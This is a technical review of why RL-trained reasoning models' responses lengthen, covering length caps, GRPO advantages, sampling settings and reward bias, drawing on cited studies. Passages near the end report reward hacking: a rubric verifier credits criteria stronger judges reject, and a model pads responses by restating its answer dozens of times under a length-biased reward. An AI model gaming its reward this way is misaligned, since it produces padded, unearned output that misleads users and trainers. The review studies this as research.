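Suppose a model writes four responses to a mathematics problem with a cap of 4,000 tokens. Three finish. The fourth would have reached the correct answer after 6,000 tokens, but the software cuts it off at the cap. The software can then give it a reward of zero, mask it (leave its tokens out of the loss), or subtract a penalty that rises with response length, from 0 at 3,000 tokens to 1 at 4,000.

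The table gives each response's GRPO advantage. The last row is the covariance between length and reward, which is positive when longer responses tend to get higher rewards.

| Response | No cap | Zero reward | Masked | Graded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, correct | +0.58 | +1.00 | +0.71 | +1.24 |
| 2,000 tokens, wrong | −1.73 | −1.00 | −1.41 | −0.14 |
| 3,600 tokens, correct | +0.58 | +1.00 | +0.71 | +0.41 |
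| 6,000 tokens, correct if finished | +0.58 | −1.00 | – | −1.51 |
| Covariance | +288 | −175 | +67 | −655 |

With no cap, the reward favours longer responses. Giving the truncated response zero reward reverses this, because the longest response in the group now counts as a failure. Masking the truncated response removes the pressure toward shorter responses, but it also excludes the longest attempt, which would have succeeded, so the covariance is smaller than with no cap. The graded penalty pushes hardest toward short responses. It also leaves the wrong 2,000-token response almost unpunished, because it now scores close to the group's average.

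The masked column applies when the code also leaves the truncated response out of the group's mean and standard deviation. If the code computes advantages first and masks afterwards, the finished responses get +1, −1 and +1. Because these don't sum to zero, the update makes finished responses more likely overall and the truncated one less likely, even though none of its tokens enter the loss. In this example, that effect slightly outweighs the remaining push toward longer responses.

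Only the graded penalty changes the reward. The scorer applies the same rule in the first three columns, so the differences among them come from sampling and the loss.

Masking truncated responses removes a penalty they should receive if they would have failed even with more tokens. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of DeepScaleR, a small reasoning model, found that most overlong responses were wrong or repeated themselves endlessly. Instead of masking these responses, the developers started with a cap of 8,192 tokens and later raised it to 16,384 and then 24,576.

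### DAPO's tests of masking and penalties

Yu and colleagues tested masking and a graded penalty when they developed DAPO. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, added changes to GRPO one at a time, and measured accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + masking of truncated responses ("overlong filtering") | 36% |
| + more room for probability ratios above 1 | 38% |
| + graded length penalty | 41% |
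| + token-mean loss | 42% |
| + discarding of all-correct and all-wrong groups | 50% |

The penalty started at 16,384 tokens and reached its maximum at 20,480. Yu and colleagues argue that penalizing sound reasoning for its length adds noise to training, and the six-point gain from masking is consistent with this. But each gain may depend on the changes made before it, and we can't tell from accuracy whether masking or the penalty changed response length.

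A graded length penalty may affect few responses. For their text-only models, Liu, Yin and colleagues set a cap of 32,768 tokens and penalized only responses that reached the last 4,096. Since their trained models averaged at most about 11,000 tokens per response, most responses probably incurred no penalty.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a length penalty that applies from the first reasoning token. Each prompt states an effort level, and the penalty per token shrinks exponentially as that level rises. GRPO compares responses only with others at the same level. After training, raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and multiplied output tokens by about 2.5. The loss was the same at every level, so the reward probably caused much of the difference in length, although the effort level stated in the prompt may also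 have encouraged longer answers.

### A smaller cap may shorten responses only slightly

Mu and colleagues continued training DeepScaleR-1.5B with smaller caps on response length, then tested it with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Average length on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 6,057 tokens to 5,719 (5.6%) with a training cap of 8,192 tokens, and to 5,597 (7.6%) with a cap of 4,096. Average accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points in both cases.

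The effect is probably small partly because a cap adds no pressure on length when every response to a problem succeeds within it. The advantages are then zero, however much the responses differ in length. Mu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each problem in two popular training sets. The eight were either all right or all wrong on 53% of the problems in one set and 73% in the other.

Length fell by 26% with the larger cap and 20% with the smaller one when training also rewarded relative brevity on problems that the model solved at least 75% of the time. This supports the explanation, because the extra reward creates a length signal in groups where the cap provides none.

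The reductions may not be this small for other models. DeepScaleR had already trained under an 8,192-token cap, which may have left little room for further shortening. Mu and colleagues also chose the checkpoint with the shortest responses among those that lost no more than one point of validation accuracy. A small cap might shorten responses further if developers accepted a larger loss of accuracy.

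The timing of the cap also seems to matter. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) measured how much responses grow on problems the model already solves. They grew more with an 8k-token cap from the start than with a 4k cap. When training began with the 4k cap and switched to 8k later, growth on these easy problems slowed, even though responses remained longer on average and on hard problems.

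### Responses can grow until they reach the cap

A length cap discourages long responses only if truncated responses score badly. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. A second language model, the verifier, graded each response against a list of weighted criteria. A response can meet many criteria before it reaches the cap, so truncation probably lowered scores much less than it does in mathematics, where the answer comes at the end.

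In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, mean response length grew during training from about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900, just below the cap of 5,000. By the end, between 35% and 96% of responses hit the cap, depending on the run. Length grew with every verifier. The optimizer could be the cause, since all the runs used the same training method, but criteria that reward covering more points could be too. The researchers say they can't tell from their observations whether the growth reflects useful detail or an incentive to be verbose.

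The truncation also makes it harder to compare verifiers, which was the purpose of the study. When GPT oss 120B was the verifier on financial questions, the truncation rate rose from 9% to 96%, and the trained model scored 0.38. Several other verifiers produced models that scored 0.45 or 0.46. GPT oss 120B may have given less useful rewards, or the responses may have lost points because they were cut off. Plesner and colleagues caution that the cap may interact differently with each verifier.

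In another run, Qwen3 1.7B's mean response length fell from 808 tokens to about one token in 40 steps. The model was training on medical questions with LFM2 24B as the verifier, whose judgments were barely better than chance. Runs with better verifiers used the same training settings, so the verifier's scores most likely caused the drop. However, Plesner and colleagues did not repeat their runs with controlled random seeds.

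### Temperature and top-p change when a response ends

Sampling settings can change response length even if the policy's parameters stay the same. A temperature of T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p and discards the rest.

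Suppose at one position the model stops with probability 20%, and two other tokens have probabilities of 50% and 30%. At a later position it stops with probability 60%, and the other two have 25% and 15%.

| Sampling setting | Chance of stopping, early position | Chance of stopping, later position |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, all tokens | 20% | 60% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 11% | 81% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 24% | 51% |
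| Temperature 1, top-p 0.7 | 0% | 71% |

Lowering the temperature or top-p makes a model less likely to stop where stopping was already unlikely, and more likely to stop where stopping was the most likely option. The effect on mean length therefore depends on the model. If a model has a small chance of stopping at many positions and no clear endpoint, top-p sampling could make its responses much longer.

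During training, top-p sampling also prevents the model from trying the discarded tokens. In the example, the model would never stop at the early position, so training could not directly reward a correct response that ended there.

Liu, Yin and colleagues sampled with top-p 0.7, while Plesner and colleagues sampled from the full vocabulary. Both teams used a temperature of 1, and neither varied these settings, so their experiments can't show how much the settings affected length. Mu and colleagues tested their models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Such settings can make test responses longer or shorter than training responses from the same policy.

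### Discarding groups that are all correct or all wrong

The last change in DAPO's ablation is to discard groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong, then sample other prompts until the batch is full. With a right-or-wrong reward, these groups have zero advantage, so removing them mainly increases the number of prompts in a batch that contribute to the reward gradient, without changing its average direction.

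This filtering can affect length indirectly. A KL penalty in the loss still acts on groups with zero advantage, so discarding them removes some of its effect. If the reward includes a length penalty, an all-correct group can have nonzero advantages that depend only on length, and code that filters by correctness would discard them.

*DLER* (2025) trained models to answer within a target number of tokens and found that filtering prompts affected response length. Early in training, about half of the prompts got zero reward on all 16 responses, mainly because every response exceeded the target. Without filtering, length tended to settle at a lower level. With filtering, it fell quickly and then rose again as the model learned to use the full target length.

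*DLER* attributes the lower level to a bias toward easy prompts that the model can already solve with short responses. This explanation is incomplete because filtering does not restore a gradient for prompts whose responses are all too long. A different mechanism could be that having more informative prompts per batch makes the updates less noisy and helps the model find longer solutions.

*Anti-Length Shift* argues that length can also drift on easy problems whose groups have zero advantage. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* found that this drift was larger when training used only prompts that the starting model solved in at most four of eight attempts than when it used the full mixture.

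### Training on the responses that finish first

A few long responses can delay an entire batch. *RollPacker* (2025) measured response lengths for Qwen2.5-14B on three kinds of task. The 75th percentile was between 755 and 1,100 tokens, depending on the task, but the longest responses reached 16,000. To avoid waiting, some systems start more responses than they need, train on the first to finish and discard the rest.

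Suppose a model writes eight responses to one problem. Four have 1,000 tokens, and one of them is correct. The other four have 8,000 tokens, and three of them are correct. Across all eight, the covariance between length and reward is +875, so exact optimization would lengthen responses. If the system keeps only the first four to finish, which are the 1,000-token responses, the covariance is zero because they all have the same length. The correct short response's advantage also rises from +1 to +1.73, because the group's success rate falls from 50% to 25%.

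In this example, the selection removes the pressure towards longer responses but does not make responses shorter, because GRPO compares the short responses only with one another. With a baseline from another source, the advantages might not sum to zero. If most were positive, training would make short responses more likely because they were the only ones in the batch.

*DORA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2026) also warns that dropping long responses distorts GRPO's advantages. Its system starts extra responses but lets each one finish under the policy version that began it, then uses it in a later batch. Over 100 training steps, rewards closely followed those from a system that waits for every response. None of the baselines drops long responses, so the comparison doesn't measure the harm from dropping them.

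*TAILROLL* (2026) describes a system that stops unusually long responses early when enough others in the group have finished. In a 40-step run on AMC12 competition problems, two settings that limited how often it stopped responses early achieved slightly higher rewards than the baseline. More aggressive stopping lowered the reward, perhaps because it removed long responses with useful information. The AMC12 result comes from a single random seed, and *TAILROLL* did not isolate the cause of the drop.

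Training can over-represent short responses even when it eventually uses every response. An asynchronous system starts updating the model while some responses are still incomplete, so short ones fill the first batches and long ones arrive later. *APRIL* (2025) described fully asynchronous systems as largely experimental, but DeepSeek now uses asynchronous generation for nearly all its reinforcement learning, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

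DeepSeek's system can discard short responses that return early, which keeps the model from overfitting to them. It can also limit how many responses from each dataset are in progress at once, so that datasets with short responses don't dominate a batch. The report does not give the size of the bias toward short responses or how much these corrections reduced it.

Another of DeepSeek's corrections could have the opposite effect. It masks tokens generated by policy versions that are too old. Long responses take more time to generate, so they are more likely to contain such tokens, and the masking may reduce their influence on the update even when the responses are complete.

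## Do reasoning models grow longer because longer reasoning is more accurate?

Reasoning models seem to grow longer partly because longer reasoning is more accurate. When longer attempts at a problem succeed more often, a reward for correct answers lengthens responses even if neither the reward nor the optimizer is flawed. But responses also grow on questions the model already answers correctly, and in some runs they grow past the length at which the model is most accurate. In other runs, responses shrink while accuracy rises.

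### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's length curve

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers, not long ones. During training, its responses still grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and its accuracy rose. DeepSeek described this growth as "a steady increase in thinking time" (quoted in Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*). On this reading, the model learned to reflect on its work and explore other solutions because doing so helped it solve harder problems.

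Suppose a model solves a hard problem 20% of the time in 1,000 tokens, and 40% of the time if it spends another 3,000 tokens checking its work. At first it checks half of its attempts, so its responses average 2,500 tokens. The covariance between length and reward is +150, so longer responses earn more reward on average. If training can make checking more common but not more reliable, the best policy is to check every attempt, which would raise the average length to 4,000 tokens.

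This kind of growth should stop by itself when additional checking no longer raises the success rate, because the covariance then falls to zero and extra length no longer earns more reward on average.

The curve alone is weak evidence for this account, because anything that increases steadily during training will rise along with accuracy. In smaller models, Liu, Chen and colleagues removed part of a similar rise in length by changing the loss. Length and accuracy also don't always move together. *SortedRL* (2026), which describes a training system that groups responses by length, reports that math performance tended to improve while responses got shorter. At comparable accuracy, models trained with this system also wrote longer responses than the baseline.

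### Incorrect answers are longer, but they come from harder questions

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and colleagues found that correct answers were shorter on average than incorrect ones. One might expect the reverse if longer reasoning were more accurate. The table gives mean lengths in tokens.

| Model and benchmark | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH500 | 3,518 | 11,519 |
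| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 7,462 | 14,269 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 3,204 | 10,436 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, MATH500 | 477 | 815 |
| Phi-4, MATH500 | 529 | 1,107 |

They take this as evidence against the belief that high accuracy requires very long reasoning. One explanation they discuss is that a longer response has more chances to reach a dead end, a state from which a correct answer is unlikely. The model may then repeat itself endlessly or wander off the problem.

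However, these averages pool all the questions in a benchmark, so they mix the effect of length with the effect of difficulty. An invented example with two questions shows how misleading this can be.

| | Success rate | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 90% | 2,000 tokens | 1,500 tokens |
| Hard question | 10% | 12,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| Both questions pooled | 50% | 3,000 tokens | 9,150 tokens |

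The correct responses are longer on each question, but the incorrect ones are three times as long on average when the questions are pooled, because most of them come from the hard question.

Difficulty clearly affects length in Fatemi and colleagues' data, where the 1.5B model's correct answers were about twice as long on AIME as on the easier MATH500. Difficulty also complicates the comparison in *SortedRL*. Its batches of long responses tended to score lower, but they generally contained questions that need more reasoning, and long responses were also more likely to hit the length limit.

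Comparing responses to the same question avoids this problem and shows whether the reward lengthens or shortens responses, but the result depends on when in training one makes the comparison. If the reward lengthens responses until extra length stops improving accuracy, the finished model may show no link between length and accuracy, even though a strong link caused the growth earlier in training.

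Even comparing long and short responses to the same question can't show whether extra tokens help or harm. A model that notices a mistake may write more while trying to fix it. Its long responses would then be wrong more often than its short ones, even if the extra reasoning corrected some of them. Reweighting whole responses by their reward would favour the short ones, but training the model to give up after every mistake would lower its accuracy.

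### Training can carry a model past its most accurate length

Nohara and colleagues tested the link between length and accuracy by training models to write at different lengths. They trained several copies of the same model on DAPO-Math-17k, some without a length penalty and others with penalties of different types and strengths. One penalty reduced the reward for correct responses that were long compared with other correct responses to the same problem. Another subtracted from the reward for every token, and subtracted more on problems that the model usually solved. They compared the trained models' average length and accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, using 16 or 64 responses to each problem.

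In the first version of the paper, the result depended on the starting model. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, accuracy generally rose with response length, and stronger penalties consistently lowered it. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. The team suggested that a base model has to learn to reason by exploring at length, while the distilled model had already learned this from DeepSeek-R1.

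The June 2026 revision weakens that explanation. In it, accuracy peaks at an intermediate length on many benchmarks for all three models tested. Qwen3-4B-Base, for example, was more accurate on AIME 2024 at about 6,600 tokens than at over 12,000. On AIME 2025, however, accuracy rose with length across the whole range, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues point out that this is the hardest of the four benchmarks, so its peak may lie beyond the lengths they tested. The best length therefore seems to depend on how hard the problems are for the model, not just on whether it started as a base model.

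Accuracy fell beyond the peak because the distilled model's individual responses scattered over more of the wrong answers. Its most frequent answer to each problem was still correct about as often as before, or more often. For example, a model might give the right answer in 70% of its responses at one length and 55% at a greater length, and a majority vote would be correct both times. Raising the test limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens didn't change the pattern, so truncation doesn't seem to explain the drop.

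Runs without a length penalty tended to end with responses longer than the most accurate length. This is evidence against the view that accuracy alone drives growth, since a policy that maximized accuracy would not exceed that length. But the evidence isn't conclusive. The penalties change what a model learns as well as how much it writes, so two models that write at different lengths may differ in other ways. The team also tested the models at a lower temperature than it used in training, and on different problems.

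### Length keeps growing on questions the model already solves

A model can't become much more accurate on questions it already answers correctly, so whether its responses to those questions keep growing is a useful test of whether accuracy explains the growth. In *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-Math-17k with a 4,096-token cap and tracked its responses to competition problems from AMC and AIME. At each of five checkpoints during the first 100 steps, they selected the problems the model solved at least 87.5% of the time, then followed each set through the rest of training.

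Keeping the sets fixed matters because reselecting the easy problems at every checkpoint would have added newly solved problems, which would probably have been harder and needed longer responses.

Accuracy on the fixed sets stayed roughly level, but length kept growing. Wan and colleagues call the excess the length-scaling tax:

tax = (current mean length − reference length) / reference length

The reference is the shortest mean length among the run's checkpoints that met an accuracy threshold on the same problems. By step 400, the tax was between 40% and 45% for all five sets. Choosing the shortest checkpoint makes the tax slightly positive even if length only fluctuates at random, but that is unlikely to explain so large an increase. The extra text doesn't look useful either. In 5,824 responses to 26 of the easy problems, words of hesitation and self-correction became more common as training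 went on, as did repeated two-word phrases.

When every response to an easy problem is correct, the problem gives GRPO no training signal. If responses to it still grow longer, the growth must come from updates on other problems, which change the same network parameters. Wan and colleagues call this behavioral spillover. To first order, an update on hard problems makes a token in an easy response more likely if the parameter change points partly in the direction that most increases that token's probability.

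Spillover explains how the growth reaches easy questions, but not what starts it. Longer attempts at hard problems may succeed more often, in which case the model learns a useful habit and applies it too widely. Or the loss may lengthen responses to hard problems without making them more accurate, and that habit would spread the same way. When Wan and colleagues trained only on hard problems, the tax rose to between 50% and 58%, as we would expect under either explanation. Their comparisons varied the data and the length cap, but not the loss.

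They also tried to stop the drift directly. When the model solved a problem in all eight attempts, their method replaced the usual update with one that kept the model close to a running average of its own recent versions. On the remaining problems, reinforcement learning continued as before. The most accurate version produced these results:

| | Ordinary training | With the new method |
|---|---|---|
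| Average accuracy | 42.9% | 44.2% |
| Easy problems | 997 tokens | 859 tokens |
| Hard problems | 2,329 tokens | 2,511 tokens |

The model could evidently improve on hard problems without writing longer responses to easy ones. But keeping a model close to an earlier version limits drift whatever the cause, so the result is consistent both with a biased loss and with a habit of writing at length that helped on hard problems and spread to easy ones.

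### When correctness rewards make responses shorter

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B with GRPO on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. The reward was the share of unit tests the code passed, with a penalty of 0.25 for responses without a code block. Median response length fell for both models, even though they divided the loss by response length. Average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.49 to 0.88 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.61 to 0.88 for GLM4 9B.

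Training responses could not exceed 4,096 tokens. Early in training, Plesner and colleagues saw long, repetitive reasoning that used up this limit before the model gave an answer. Getting to the code sooner would have earned more reward, so the reward may largely explain why responses got shorter. They did not measure how often responses hit the limit, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from finishing more answers and how much from better programming.

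A tight budget seems to have had a similar effect in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), where the model answers several problems in one response under a fixed token cap, so tokens spent on one problem are unavailable for the others. For an 8B model, the accuracy reward rose from 0.14 over the first 50 steps to 0.51 over the last 50, while mean length fell by 27%, from 6,867 tokens to 5,034.

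Responses also shortened steadily as reward rose in *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which trains an agent to search for medical information. The paper attributes this to more targeted searching with fewer redundant tool calls. The agent also completed more questions within its limits on tool calls and context, which may explain part of the rise in reward.

Whether longer reasoning improves accuracy depends on the starting model, the task and the token budget. R1-Zero started with responses of a few hundred tokens and trained on hard problems, so longer reasoning could help it a lot. Qwen3 8B trained on fairly simple programming tasks, and its reasoning often exceeded the token limit at the start. These opposite trends are consistent if the reward pushes each model toward the length at which it succeeds most often. The task matters even with the same starting model. Liu, Yin and colleagues found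 that responses shrank on visual questions and grew after they added competition mathematics.

Still, the optimizer can also affect whether responses grow or shrink. In preliminary runs, Nohara and colleagues generated responses to 512 problems at a time and updated the model on 32 problems per step, so many updates used responses from an older version of the model. Response length fell, and so did accuracy on validation problems. When they kept the same reward but generated responses to 64 problems and made one update on all of them, length rose throughout training and accuracy did not fall. They suspect that the first setup widened a mismatch between the token probabilities computed by the generation software and those computed by the training software.

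*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) gives another example, from looped language models, which pass each token through the same layers several times. Its training method applies the final reward to the intermediate passes as well as the last one. This method and GRPO both rewarded only correct final answers, but this method led to much shorter responses. The difference in length must therefore come from how they assign credit, though crediting the intermediate passes may shorten responses by helping the model reach answers sooner.

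### Cutting length without losing accuracy

If a model can be just as accurate with far fewer tokens, its accuracy didn't depend on the ones it lost. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, tried to remove such tokens with Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), which multiplies each response's reward by

1 / (1 + α · |y| / mean length of the group)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose α is 1 and the group averages 2,000 tokens. A correct response then earns 0.67 if it has 1,000 tokens and 0.40 if it has 3,000. An incorrect response earns 0 at any length. If the penalty were subtracted instead, a short wrong answer would score better than a long wrong one, so the model could gain reward by being brief without solving anything. Li and colleagues found that subtracting a penalty consistently lowered performance.

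They compared GR³ with ordinary GRPO and with rules that withhold the reward from correct responses above a fixed length. After 800 training steps, the scores and mean lengths were:

| | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0, 12,885 tokens | 87.2, 5,788 tokens |
| GR³ | 44.0, 8,760 tokens | 88.7, 2,405 tokens |
| No reward above 8k tokens | 34.8, 6,684 tokens | 87.6, 2,918 tokens |
| No reward above 4k tokens | 32.5, 3,419 tokens | 86.5, 1,438 tokens |

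GR³ used 32% fewer tokens than GRPO on AIME and 58% fewer on MATH500, and scored slightly higher on both. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* concludes in its lay summary that stronger models don't necessarily need to think longer. Some length does matter, however. The fixed limits made little difference to scores on MATH500 but lowered them by 6 to 9 points on AIME, which is much harder.

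Wan and colleagues found a similar contrast with an agent that searches the web to answer questions. Adding a length penalty cut responses to easy questions from 3,532 tokens to 2,708, but accuracy fell from 29.5% to 22.6%. Their own method shortened easy responses to almost the same length, 2,706 tokens, with an accuracy of 30.7%. The two agents differed in length mainly on hard questions, where the penalized agent averaged 3,426 tokens and theirs 4,252, so the longer responses to hard questions probably improved accuracy.

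Nohara and colleagues tried a published method for shortening responses, which samples 16 responses to each problem and trains only on the shortest eight. Responses became longer than in an ordinary run. The team suspects that the model never learned to avoid long failures because the method discarded them along with the other long responses.

Like other length penalties, GR³ can't show why responses grew. Some of the length may have been there before that training run. Li and colleagues' scores suggest that they used the 1.5B distilled model, which already averaged about 12,000 tokens on AIME 2024 when Fatemi and colleagues tested it. If so, GR³ mostly removed length the model had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

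Reward can also cause wasteful growth. A correctness reward does not penalize length, so it favours a response that is 3,000 tokens longer even if the extra tokens raise the success rate by only one percentage point. Most users would probably prefer the shorter response.

A model might need long attempts to find its first solutions to a hard problem, and later learn to reach the same answers directly. The early growth in length would then have been useful, so a short final response doesn't prove that the model could have learned without writing long ones.

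## Which experiments can tell the causes apart?

The clearest evidence comes from training runs that start from the same model and differ only in the reward or only in the loss. Few published comparisons are this well controlled. Even those that are show only that a cause matters under certain conditions, not how much of the length growth it explains in another run.

| Design | Held fixed | Varied | What the result can show | Example |
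|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward, different loss | Reward, prompts, starting model | Loss, advantages or clipping | Whether the optimizer affects length under that reward | GRPO and GSPO on the same visual questions |
| Same loss, different reward | Optimizer, prompts, starting model | Reward | Whether the reward affects length under that optimizer | A verifier and a reward model on the same math problems |
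| Constant or random reward | Zero covariance between reward and length | Number of training steps | Whether the optimizer changes length by itself | PPO on problems the model never solves |
| Length-only reward | Optimizer, prompts, starting model | Reward, which now ignores content | What optimizing length alone does to responses | Singhal and colleagues' target-length formula |
| Only correct or only incorrect responses | Reward, prompts, starting model | Which responses enter the loss | Whether successes and failures affect length differently | Fine-tuning with and without incorrect responses |
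| Length-stratified analysis | The finished models | Nothing, since it only regroups responses | How much of the reward gain came with length, but not why length grew | Singhal and colleagues' 20-token buckets |

### Removing a reward's length bias in steps

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, varied how strongly the reward depended on length and kept the optimizer the same. After 800 steps of ordinary PPO on mathematics problems, they froze the value network and used its prediction at a response's last token as the reward, instead of checking the answer.

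The predictions separated correct from incorrect responses well, but among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones scored lower, with a correlation of −0.43. Li and colleagues estimated how the score changed with length among responses with the same outcome, then subtracted that curve. The full correction lowered the scores of the shortest responses by 0.108 and raised those of the longest by 0.129.

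One run used no correction and one used the whole curve. Two others followed the curve only up to 2,828 or 3,558 tokens and held the correction constant beyond that. The strength in the table is the spread of the correction within a group of eight responses, divided by the score gap between correct and incorrect responses.

| Strength of correction | Steps | Change in length | Truncated at the end | AIME 2026 accuracy, peak and final |
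|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 5% | 23.8%, 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 23% | 24.2%, 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 26% | 25.4%, 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 97% | 29.2%, 16.2% |

All four runs used the same starting policy, problems and PPO settings, and their rewards differed only by a function of length. The difference in reward is therefore the best explanation for why responses shrank in some runs and grew in others.

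Li and colleagues ran each strength only once, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. In three runs of another condition with identical settings, responses ended 2–7% shorter than they began. Variation of that size could explain the −4.2%, but hardly a range of almost 70 percentage points. The runs also stopped at different steps, but that doesn't explain the pattern either. Responses in the fully corrected run had already grown from 3,812 tokens to 4,556 by step 110, while those in the uncorrected run had lost a third of their length by step 87.

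When Li and colleagues used the same PPO settings with a verifier's right-or-wrong reward, the length of training responses stayed flat, so this optimizer does not lengthen responses under every reward. But the settings exclude most of the suspected optimizer causes. Every token had equal weight, λ was 1, there was no KL penalty, and each batch was used for only one gradient step, so clipping never took effect. The experiment therefore can't rule out those causes in other training runs.

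The reward still depended on length after the full correction. When Li and colleagues tested a similar curve, the corrected score still fell with length among correct responses (correlation −0.26) and rose with length among incorrect ones (+0.22). Much of the added text was also useless. In the fully corrected run, responses went from stating their answer an average of 1.8 times to 68 times.

Giving every response above a score threshold the same reward of 1 worked better. When Li and colleagues combined this with an even stronger length correction, response length stayed within 13% of its starting value for more than 300 steps.

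### Swapping a verifier for a reward model

Comparisons between RLHF and reasoning training usually change both the prompts and the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated their effects by training Qwen3-4B-Base with the same PPO recipe in every run. Each run used 5,000 prompts from competition mathematics, multi-subject web questions or open-ended chat. The reward came from either a verifier that checked the final answer or a reward model that scored the whole response.

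The table shows median response length on AlpacaEval's general instructions. The starting model's median was 668 tokens.

| Training prompts | Verifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 434–440 | 400 |
| Web questions | 434–440 | 528 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | – | 665 |
| Chat | – | 729 |

Replacing the verifier with the reward model shortened responses by about 40 tokens on mathematics prompts but lengthened them by about 90 on web prompts. The reward's effect on length therefore seems to depend on the prompts, possibly because chat and web questions leave more room for explanations that a reward model can score highly, whereas a math problem mostly calls for the steps to an answer.

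The mathematics comparison is particularly well controlled because both runs used the same prompts in the same order. But each figure comes from a single run, so the 40-token difference could be chance. The web comparison has another complication, because its verifier subtracted 0.5 when it found no final answer, which may have discouraged rambling.

These lengths were also measured on test instructions, so they show how habits from training carry over to other prompts. On MATH500, the trained models' median lengths were all between 433 and 557 tokens, compared with 466 before training, so measuring length only on mathematics would have missed most of the reward's effect.

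In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) also changed the scorer and kept the other training settings fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B to check responses against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models then rescored the responses.

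With GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

A more accurate verifier did not solve the whole problem. Judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges who rated overall quality without them preferred the original. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the gains were concentrated in criteria that check whether a response includes something, and that these criteria were associated with longer responses. This correlation suggests but does not prove that the criteria can favour length even when the verifier applies them correctly.

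### Constant and random rewards

When PPO was trained on problems the model never solved, its responses still grew longer. The reward never varied, which suggests that the optimizer caused the growth. This test is much less useful for GRPO, because a constant reward makes all of its advantages zero.

A random reward, such as a coin flip for each response, gives GRPO nonzero advantages without favouring any length. But training with it can't reveal the bias from dividing the loss by response length. On the first step after sampling, that bias depends on the covariance between 1/|y| and the reward, which is zero for coin flips. Short responses get larger updates than long ones, but these are as likely to be positive as negative. Length could therefore stay flat under random rewards even if the division lengthened responses under a real reward. The test is better suited to finding bias from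 clipping, repeated gradient steps or a value network.

Noise alone can also raise average length. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of stopping at every position, so its responses average 100 tokens. If random updates are equally likely to double or halve that chance, about half of the runs will end with responses averaging 50 tokens and the rest with responses averaging 200, for an overall average of 125. Longer responses in a single run with random rewards are therefore weak evidence of a consistent bias.

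Random rewards may change other behaviour too. *RL in Name Only?* cites experiments in which random rewards produced strong performance in Qwen models. It explains this result by arguing that random rewards mainly affect the advantage estimates, which it describes as inessential. This explanation is incomplete because the paper's alternative to GRPO still uses a verifier to separate correct from incorrect responses, and random rewards remove that information. Experiments that use random rewards as a control for length should also track accuracy.

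### Training on only correct or only incorrect responses

Removing incorrect responses from the loss still leaves the model training toward responses with higher reward. Because probabilities sum to one, making correct responses more likely makes incorrect ones less likely, and vice versa. If every token has equal weight and the model takes one step per batch, the expected update for a given prompt has the same direction whether the model trains on correct responses, incorrect responses or both.

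But the size of the update can differ greatly. If the model solves a prompt one time in eight, GRPO's expected update from correct responses alone is about seven times as large as that from incorrect ones alone. If the model solves the prompt seven times in eight, the ratio reverses. Training on only correct responses therefore gives more weight to hard prompts, relative to easy ones, than training on only incorrect responses does.

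If the two kinds of training produce different lengths, the cause could be this difference in emphasis, or it could be length division, clipping, repeated steps or noise. It can't be the reward's direction on each prompt, because that is the same in both.

*RL in Name Only?* replaced GRPO with repeated supervised fine-tuning on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote five responses to each puzzle, and a verifier sorted them into correct and incorrect. One version of the method only raised the probability of correct responses, while the other also lowered the probability of incorrect ones, with the same fixed weight of 0.5.

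When training used only correct responses, correct and incorrect responses stayed similar in length. When it used both, correct responses grew slightly, while incorrect ones shrank at first and then grew substantially, as they did under GRPO. The paper concludes that responses get longer because every token gets the same advantage and the loss is scaled by response length, rather than because of better reasoning.

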